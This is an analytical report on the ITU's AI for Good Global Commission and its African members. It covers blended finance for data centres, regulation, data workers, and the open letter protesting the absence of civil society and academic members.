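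The money from the Emirates is for education, agriculture and infrastructure, according to Njaaga in *UAE commits $1 billion to AI projects in Africa*. Akinwumi Adesina, a former AfDB president, proposed the Frontier Technology Fund, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*. Morocco wants to develop AI at home instead of importing it, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Morocco Plans $256m Fund for AI Startups*.

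Adding these sums together would be a mistake, because the same investment in a Kenyan data centre could count towards the AI 10 Billion Initiative, Adesina's US$50 billion and the Africa AI Fund.

#### How blended finance works

Munga suggests that the Commission help raise private equity and blended finance. In blended finance, a development bank, donor or government accepts a lower return or more risk so that private investors will join a project they would otherwise turn down.

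Suppose a data centre in Lomé would cost US$100 million and earn US$11 million a year after running costs. That is a return of 11 per cent, but private investors want 15 per cent because they consider Togo risky. A development bank could lend US$40 million at 5 per cent, for which the project would pay US$2 million a year. The remaining US$9 million would go to the private investors, who had put in US$60 million. That gives them their 15 per cent. (To keep the sums simple, the example ignores repayment of the loan itself.)

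The development bank pays for this by taking a low return on a risky project. If the data centre found fewer customers and earned only US$9 million, private investors would still get 15 per cent under a contract that paid them first, and the bank would get nothing.

In the example, each public dollar attracts US$1.50 of private money, so the Africa AI Fund would need US$24 billion from public or charitable sources. In poor countries, public money has usually attracted much less. If each public dollar attracted only 50 cents, the fund would need US$40 billion from those sources.

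It is hard to see who would provide that. According to News Ghana, public debt in Africa averaged 66 per cent of GDP in 2024, and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* says that development aid is declining and that AI's benefits take a long time to appear, which makes it harder for a finance minister to put AI ahead of hospitals.

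#### What the Commissioners could do about money

None of the 44 seats belongs to a development bank, which is a serious gap if the Commission is to arrange blended finance. The closest link is Alexander De Croo, who heads UNDP and could bring projects from the AI 10 Billion Initiative. ITU could offer the president of the African Development Bank one of the promised new seats.

On the private side, Chamath Palihapitiya and Lu Zhang run investment firms. But the companies may be more useful as customers than as investors. If Microsoft signed a ten-year contract to rent half of the data centre in Lomé, the centre's income would be much more certain, and private investors might accept 11 per cent without public help.

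Commissioners are not obliged to invest, lend or sign such a contract. The executives answer to shareholders and will mostly put money where they expect customers. According to AlgeriaTech, MTN Nigeria finished the first phase of a US$235 million data centre in 2025, a year before the Commission began. If MTN announced another one in Lagos at the 2027 summit, the company might have planned to build it regardless of the Commission.

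Private money also tends to go to a few countries. News Ghana quotes Mataboge as saying that Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt received over 83 per cent of AI start-up funding in early 2025. Of the four African countries with governments on the Commission, only Nigeria is in that group. Rwanda, Namibia and Togo therefore have more reason to ask for public or blended finance, while Nigeria may do fairly well without it.

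Munga's approach also differs from the African Union's. In its strategy, the AU argues that AI in Africa should rely mainly on investment by African governments and companies, so that control of the technology stays on the continent, but it concedes that the African private sector's contribution is "insignificant". It also planned a regional fund that would draw on international and charitable money. Foreign companies could provide money sooner, though they would probably own more of what their money paid for.

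### Laws and standards

Munga hopes the Commission will promote technical standards and work with the organisations that write them. She also sees African governments moving towards binding laws, as Nigeria is trying to do.

African governments have made some progress on policy. The AU counted six stand-alone national AI strategies in 2024. Mzekandaba reports 15 by early 2026 and says over 40 countries have data protection laws or authorities. But enforcement often lags because regulators lack staff and money. Munga does not say which standards the Commission should promote first, so this part of her proposal is hard to assess.

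It would be useful for African regulators to accept each other's test results. A start-up in Lomé with a tool that checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis might otherwise have to pay for separate tests in Togo, Nigeria, Rwanda and Namibia. If the four governments agreed on one test, the company would pay once, and each regulator would need fewer specialists. The governments could do this without the companies' permission. Bogdan-Martin could offer ITU's standards experts to help write the test, and the Declaration's commitment to cross-border markets would give other African governments a reason to join.

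### Uses of AI built by young Africans

Munga considers local uses of AI especially urgent, and she wants young Africans to build them. More than 300 million will reach working age within ten years, according to UNDP, and African economies already have too few formal jobs. She links youth unemployment to the recent "Gen Z" protests in several countries. She mentions Ethiopia's programme to train five million coders as one way to build skills.

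Training coders may not be enough, because AI tools can now write much routine code and an introductory course is a weaker route to a job than it used to be. Someone who knows how cassava farmers in Benue decide when to plant may have a better chance of building something useful with those tools. That person would still need customers, which Munga recognises by calling for market structures as well as skills.

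Governments could be African companies' first customers. Under the Declaration's "Africa-first" approach, Togo's health ministry could reserve a small contract for an African company that makes an appointment assistant in Ewe. MTN and Orange could let small developers reach their subscribers and collect payments by mobile money for a low fee. This would cost the operators little and earn them some extra traffic.

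The AU's priority sectors only partly match those where the AfDB expects the largest gains from AI. The bank projects that AI could add up to US$1 trillion to Africa's GDP by 2035, with 58 per cent of it in agriculture, trade, manufacturing, finance and health. The AU's other two priorities, education and climate change, are not among the five. Investors may therefore be slow to pay for a tool that helps a teacher in rural Namibia, even if it works well, in which case public money would have to cover more of the cost.

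### Harms

Munga thinks the Commission should address harms from AI in its AI Trust area. These include job losses, the exploitation of people who label data for AI companies, cybersecurity incidents involving AI agents, governments that use technology to track their critics, and models that exclude African languages.

The treatment of data workers may be the easiest place to start, because AI companies and African governments both have seats on the Commission. AI companies often hire people in countries such as Kenya through contractors to label images or rate chatbots' answers. The companies on the Commission could publish the names of their contractors and set a minimum rate of pay. An African government acting alone might worry that a contractor would move to a neighbouring country if it enforced its labour law strictly. A common minimum agreed through the African Union would reduce that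 risk.

Surveillance is much harder for the Commission to discuss, because some African governments, including Rwanda's, would have to criticise their own conduct.

### Turning the Scientific Panel's findings into practical steps

In her most original proposal, Munga suggests that the Commission define practical responses to the findings of the Scientific Panel, which may not prescribe policy itself. UN resolution 79/325, which created the panel, encourages UN agencies such as ITU to take the panel's work into account when they help countries build capacity.

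If the panel finds good evidence in its next report that chatbots miss warning signs in pregnancy when women write in Kiswahili, ITU's secretariat could ask the Commissioners before the 2027 summit who could act on it. Google might agree to publish its test scores, UNESCO might find translators, and the African ministers might agree to use the scores when they buy chatbots. A call to action would name each of them with a date, and the secretariat would report a year later on what had happened.

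This would give the Commission a job that the other UN bodies do not have. But the Commissioners could choose which findings to follow up. They might welcome one about farmers who need better weather forecasts and ignore one about a few companies controlling most of the world's AI chips. The panel has a rule against prescribing policy partly to protect its independence, and the Commission is not independent of the industry. The secretariat could limit selective follow-up by publishing a response to every major finding, with a reason whenever the Commission decided not to act.

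ITU also has no duty to try any of this. The resolution only encourages agencies to use the panel's work, and only to build capacity, which may not include limiting powerful companies.

### Whether the African members would act together

The African Commissioners can already use the Africa AI Council to agree on joint requests. Smart Africa's board set up the Council in November 2025, according to the press release *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (allAfrica, 2025). Bogdan-Martin and Mataboge sit on that board with Kagame. Tijani, Lawson and Rwanda's Paula Ingabire are among the Council's 15 members. Of the four African governments on the Commission, only Namibia's has no minister on the Council, so someone would have to bring Theofelus in.

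The Council also includes people from Google, Microsoft and Orange, so the Commission mainly adds seniority. The companies' managers for Africa, who sit on the Council, can run a pilot project in Kigali, but Microsoft's president and Orange's chief executive, who sit on the Commission, can change what their whole companies do.

The African governments also compete with each other. If Amazon planned one data centre for West Africa, Tijani would want it in Nigeria and Lawson in Togo, and each might offer tax breaks that left both countries worse off. The governments have more reason to cooperate on things they can share, such as GPU hours open to any African university or a common set of medical test questions. They would probably be wise to leave the location of data centres out of a joint request.

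African leadership on AI is spread across several people and groups. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, is the AU's champion for AI and digital health but has no seat on the Commission. On 1 December, Smart Africa and DIAL launched an AI Leaders Collective to turn Africa's AI priorities into results, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026). An executive who wanted to avoid a difficult request could therefore suggest taking it to another group.

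Others in Africa have made similar arguments to Munga's. Sunil Geness, who handles government affairs in Africa for the German software company SAP, wants "54 nations aligning where they can, rather than negotiating as 54 separate voices". He also wants the AU strategy to lead to national plans and investment. SAP (2026) published his comments the day after the Commission's launch. The company sells software to governments and would benefit from that investment, but his advice is still sensible. The Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa’s artificial intelligence sovereignty* (2026) emphasises infrastructure more, arguing that without massive investment in power, connectivity and computing, Africa's ambitions for governing AI will remain aspirational.

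### Companies that would profit from closing the gap

Munga worries that spreading AI may reproduce the concentration it is supposed to reduce, because this spread "relies on the same firms and infrastructures that produce it". The University of Cape Town's *AI in Africa* (2025) reports that only 32 countries host specialised AI data centres and that the United States and China account for over 90 per cent of them. AlgeriaTech puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the world's cloud computing market at 63 per cent, and all three companies have seats on the Commission.

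Free cloud credits could make African start-ups dependent on one supplier, much as Rwanda's government could become dependent on Anthropic. Tsado and Lee write that leading African researchers typically use up their credits within a few months. A start-up that had built its product on Amazon's system would probably start paying Amazon when its credits ran out.

Tsado and Lee prefer to install chips in Africa and offer them at a subsidised rate. They estimate that US$1 million of cloud credits would support 10 start-ups for two years, with five hours a day on an Nvidia A100 chip. The same money spent on chips in Africa would support 15 start-ups for at least five years with twice the daily use, or more than seven times as many hours in total.

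The comparison probably overstates the advantage of the local option. It assumes a cloud price of about US$33 an hour, roughly what Amazon then charged for a server with eight A100 chips, and much of the advantage could disappear with a cheaper supplier. Tsado also co-founded an organisation that works on such installations. Nvidia would sell the chips either way, but local technicians learn to run them when they are owned locally, a benefit the comparison leaves out.

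The African Commissioners should judge companies' offers of help by their terms and not refuse them because the companies profit, since few would stay in Africa for long otherwise. They could ask that start-ups be able to move their data and models to another supplier without a fee, that companies publish at the start the price they will charge after the free period, and that part of any donated computing power go to machines in African universities.

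## The open letter on missing civil society and academic members

The African Commissioners would negotiate such terms for people who have no seat. *Rethinking Norm-Setting in Africa's Digital Present* (Junck, 2026) reports, for example, that ride-hailing apps in Nigeria set drivers' pay and assign work using algorithms that the drivers cannot inspect. A driver in Lagos who wanted the Commission to discuss this would probably have to go through Tijani, who is also trying to attract technology companies to Nigeria. MTN's Mupita would have even less reason to raise it.

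The objection that governments and companies do not speak for all Africans is stronger for some countries than others. Namibians can vote out a government that represents them badly, and Theofelus arguably has a better claim to speak for them than any charity does. Rwandans have fewer ways to correct their government, which imprisons online critics. But even a freely elected minister may not want to tell 43 other Commissioners about her ministry's failures. Junck cites a 2024 index in which 30 of 40 African countries lacked robust safeguards on AI, so many complaints about AI in Africa are partly complaints about governments.

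On 9 July 2026, the day after the Commission first met, ECNL announced the open letter to Bogdan-Martin about the missing groups.

### An argument from ITU's own history

ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* praises ITU at some length before objecting to the "apparent absence of meaningful civil society and academic representation" in the Commission. Its main argument is that ITU is departing from its own tradition.

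That tradition goes back to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, with ITU leading. The signatories credit the summit with making internet governance multistakeholder, meaning that governments, companies, technical experts, academics and civil society all take part. They write that ITU has advanced this model for more than 20 years, and find the Commission's membership hard to reconcile with it.

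Three days before ECNL's announcement, Bogdan-Martin (2026) recalled the same summit in *Remarks at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describing it as the occasion when "stakeholders from around the globe" came to Geneva to discuss the internet.

UN member states have also endorsed the model more recently. Derechos Digitales (2026), a Chilean digital rights group, quoted two UN texts in an April letter to the Global Dialogue's co-chairs. The Global Digital Compact calls for "the meaningful participation of all stakeholders" in governing AI, and the outcome document of the 20-year review of WSIS reaffirms multistakeholder cooperation. Neither passage entitles anyone to a seat on an advisory body, so the open letter's signatories are asking ITU to be consistent.

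They also make a practical case that people with different interests reach more durable decisions if they argue openly first. Suppose the Commission called on health ministries to share patient records for training medical models. If patients' groups had already argued about consent, the call would probably include conditions. Otherwise the argument might start only when a ministry tried to act on the call, and could then stop the project.

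### What the signatories asked for

The signatories asked ITU for "meaningful, independent" participation by civil society and academia within the Commission itself. They also asked for structured ways for civil society to inform the Commission's work throughout the year. They did not propose a number of seats or say who should choose the new members, so ITU could appoint one professor and say it had met the request.

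The year-round arrangement could matter more than a seat on the Commission. For example, ITU's secretariat could send a standing group of organisations the draft agenda in January and the draft call to action in May, then publish their comments and its replies. Sending only the finished draft would repeat a practice the signatories complain about, in which civil society comments "after priorities have already been established".

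The signatories also asked ITU to clarify how the Commission relates to the Global Dialogue, the Scientific Panel and other UN work on AI. The Commission's founding document says only, in one sentence, that its work will "complement" theirs.

A small organisation needs a better answer than that to plan its year. If a group in Nairobi wants AI companies to disclose what their contractors pay Kenyan data workers, it could send evidence to the Scientific Panel, speak at the Global Dialogue or lobby the Commissioners. It may be able to afford only one of these, and it cannot choose sensibly without knowing whether the Commission will act on what the Panel and the Dialogue produce.

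### Who signed

ECNL's count of more than 45 signatories consists of 37 organisations and 11 individuals, but the Chilean group Amaranta seems to be listed twice, which would leave 36 organisations. The table sorts them by where they are based.

| Region | Organisations | Names |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 9 | Including the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Committee to Protect Journalists and WITNESS |
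| Africa | 8 | CIPESA, KICTANet, Lawyers Hub Africa, Mtoto News, Paradigm Initiative, Women of Uganda Network (WOUGNET), and two centres that work on AI, CAIEGA and CAIMSA |
| Latin America | 7 | Including Derechos Digitales, Fundación Karisma and InternetLab |
| South Asia | 6 | Including IT for Change, Digital Rights Foundation and Digital Rights Nepal |
| Europe | 3 | Ada Lovelace Institute, ECNL, 5Rights Foundation |
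| Southeast Asia | 1 | SAFEnet |
| Arab states | 1 | Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism |
| Worldwide network | 1 | Association for Progressive Communications |

Roughly 23 of the 36 organisations, or nearly two-thirds, come from the Global South, compared with at most 12 of the Commission's 44 members. They include groups from Latin America, South Asia and the Arab states, three regions with no government on the Commission. The origins of one or two organisations are uncertain (Diversa, for instance, is probably Latin American).

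KICTANet, Lawyers Hub Africa and Mtoto News are Kenyan, CIPESA and WOUGNET are Ugandan, and Paradigm Initiative is Nigerian. At least two of the individuals, Linda Bonyo and Margaret Nyambura Ndung'u, are also Kenyan. Bonyo founded Lawyers Hub, and Ndung'u was briefly Kenya's ICT minister in 2024.

The letter has signatories from Kenya and Uganda, which have no Commissioner. But of the four African countries whose governments are on the Commission, only Nigeria clearly has a signatory, and none of the African organisations that signed is clearly from a French-speaking country. Neither the Commission nor its critics appears to have consulted people such as farmers in northern Togo.

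Nobody elected these organisations, and many depend on donors. Junck, whose research centre receives money from foundations and companies, writes that donors help set the agenda for civil society in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. The groups' claim to a seat therefore rests less on representing Africans than on knowing things that ministers and executives don't know or prefer not to discuss.

### What the African groups might raise

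Government contracts are one such subject. *Power, Rights and AI* (2026), published by Forus, a worldwide network of non-governmental organisations, describes a warning that Paradigm Initiative gave during the summit week. It said that governments buying AI systems can become dependent on foreign suppliers, especially if they cannot assess a system independently or negotiate safeguards. A minister who has signed such a contract has little reason to criticise it in front of the supplier. Someone from Paradigm Initiative could ask Kagame and Anthropic's Jack Clark what Rwanda will pay for Claude when its credits run out.

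Another issue is the treatment of data workers. WOUGNET and CAIEGA were partners in a session alongside the summit called "AI for good, but for whom?", where trade unionists, lawyers, technologists and policymakers used realistic scenarios to test how different rules for AI would work. The organisers were especially concerned with countries that supply the labour, data and raw materials for AI but have little say over the products. An African minister might share that concern but also hope that a foreign company will open a data-labelling centre and hire 500 people. A trade unionist could more easily ask what those workers would earn and whether they could get counselling after a day of looking at violent images.

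Surveillance is even harder for ministers to bring up, because a government is unlikely to offer its own police as an example. Kenyans organised online against the killing of women and against a 2024 finance bill, and Junck writes that the same digital tools exposed activists to more surveillance.

Governments can restrict discussion of these issues, as happened in Zambia this year. RightsCon, a large annual conference on digital rights, was due to take place there in May. It was cancelled after reported Chinese pressure on the Zambian government, according to Junck. African groups lost a chance to meet on their own continent two months before the Commission met in Geneva.

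### Livingstone and Coppi

Sonia Livingstone, a child safety expert at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, thinks organisations on the ground are "quickest to hear" from people whom AI harms. She told Stokel-Walker that these organisations often work with marginalised people or in extreme conditions.

Livingstone's argument is plausible. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice in Kiswahili, a women's helpline might hear of three cases in a week, while the health ministry's statistics might never show a pattern. But the Commission meets once a year, so a helpline worker on the Commission who heard of the cases in August would have to wait until the following summer to tell the other Commissioners. Her argument therefore supports a permanent reporting channel to the secretariat at least as much as a seat on the Commission.

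Giulio Coppi, senior humanitarian officer at the digital rights organisation Access Now, criticises the summit as well as the commission's membership. He told Stokel-Walker that the Global Dialogue had warned of AI's humanitarian risks, while the summit "spent the week listening to what the industry say 'good' means". Access Now did not sign the letter.

Access Now held a one-hour counter-event on 15 July. Its *Not AI for Good* criticises the UN's partnerships with technology companies that it describes as increasingly implicated in human rights abuses and armed conflict. The speakers included Coppi, the AI researcher Abeba Birhane and Luxembourg's ambassador for cybersecurity and digitalisation.

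Two or three civil society seats would do little to address Coppi's criticism, because the companies would still hold a majority and the Commission would depend on their goodwill. The added seats might even make the Commission look more balanced than it is. The letter's signatories seem to think this risk is worth taking, since they offered to work under ITU's leadership.

### The change to the Commission's website

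ITU removed civil society from the *About Us* page between 30 June and 19 August. The June copy of the AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission* lists government, business, international institutions and civil society as groups that the Commission brings together, and the August copy lists only the first three.

In the August copy of its *About Us* text, the AI for Good Global Commission also promises new members who will broaden its "expertise and stakeholder perspectives". The same promise was on its home page by 11 August. The rest of the text stayed almost the same, including the description of the Commission as "a high-level multistakeholder group".

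ITU has not publicly explained the edit. The shorter list was in use before the letter. The subtitle of Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026), dated 2 July, mentions only leaders from government, business and international organisations. The August wording fits the founding members better than the June wording, but it is less consistent with the word "multistakeholder".

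### The case for the existing membership

Civil society has some presence on the Commission. Jesper Brodin and Father Eric Salobir both head non-profit organisations, and the letter's signatories refer at one point to civil society's "limited presence". The B Team (2021), which Brodin chairs, describes itself as a collective of business and civil society leaders. Brodin was running IKEA's main retail company when he became chair of The B Team. According to the AI for Good Global Commission, Salobir's foundation advises public and private decision-makers on ethics, aiming to increase respect for human rights.

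Salobir in particular could raise the issues of surveillance or working conditions, and as a priest he may find it easier than a government minister would to embarrass a chief executive. But both men are European and work mainly with people who already have power. Neither seems to have the direct contact with affected Africans that Livingstone has in mind.

Civil society also had access to the Global Dialogue. In Access Now's *Oral Statement* (2026), delivered in a human rights session on 7 July, policy analyst Franco Giandana Gigena told delegates that AI was strengthening the surveillance of protesters and journalists, and he called for binding rules. The letter's signatories thanked the Dialogue's co-chairs for including groups like theirs. ITU could therefore argue that the UN already provides a forum for everyone and that the Commission does not need to be another one.

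This argument is reasonable but has two weaknesses. Speaking at the Dialogue doesn't put anyone in a small meeting with the heads of Nvidia and Amazon, and Forus reports that civil society groups left Geneva unsure how they could take part in the Dialogue's next steps before the New York session.

The other defence is that leaving these groups out lets the Commission move faster. In the launch text published by ITEdgeNews, the Commission promises to work "at the speed the technology demands". A chief executive can agree to a project without consulting anyone else in the room, while a rights group may first want to see the contract and talk to its members. Executives might also speak less frankly, or stop attending, if organisations that publicly criticise them were present.

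Frankness may be a real concern, but speed is a weak reason to exclude people from a body with 44 members and one regular meeting a year. Four more Commissioners would not slow it down much. The Broadband Commission, founded in 2010, had university experts among its members and still set its first targets in 2011. Checking a project with the people it affects can also save time, since a company may otherwise have to withdraw it later.

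### No public reply so far

By early December 2026, ITU had apparently not answered the letter publicly or named any new Commissioners. AI for Good's blog published dozens of posts between July and 6 November, but none of their headlines mentioned a reply or new Commissioners. ITU may have replied privately. The signatories had asked to meet Bogdan-Martin in Geneva during the summit week, but it is not publicly known whether she met them.

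The blog shows that ITU does give some of the missing groups a platform at the summit. The Global Network Initiative, which signed the letter, joined Google and ITU on a panel about AI oversight. Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria, spoke on another panel about which developments in AI matter most, so ITU could find an African academic to appoint among its own summit speakers.

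It probably would not need to change any rules either, since it filled at least one founding seat simply by inviting Singapore's minister, as MDDI reported. Bogdan-Martin won a second term in November, so she will still be in office to invite new members.

The African signatories may be able to ask her staff about the letter in December, when the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting in which ITU takes part, is due to be held in Nairobi. KICTANet, Lawyers Hub Africa and Mtoto News are based there.
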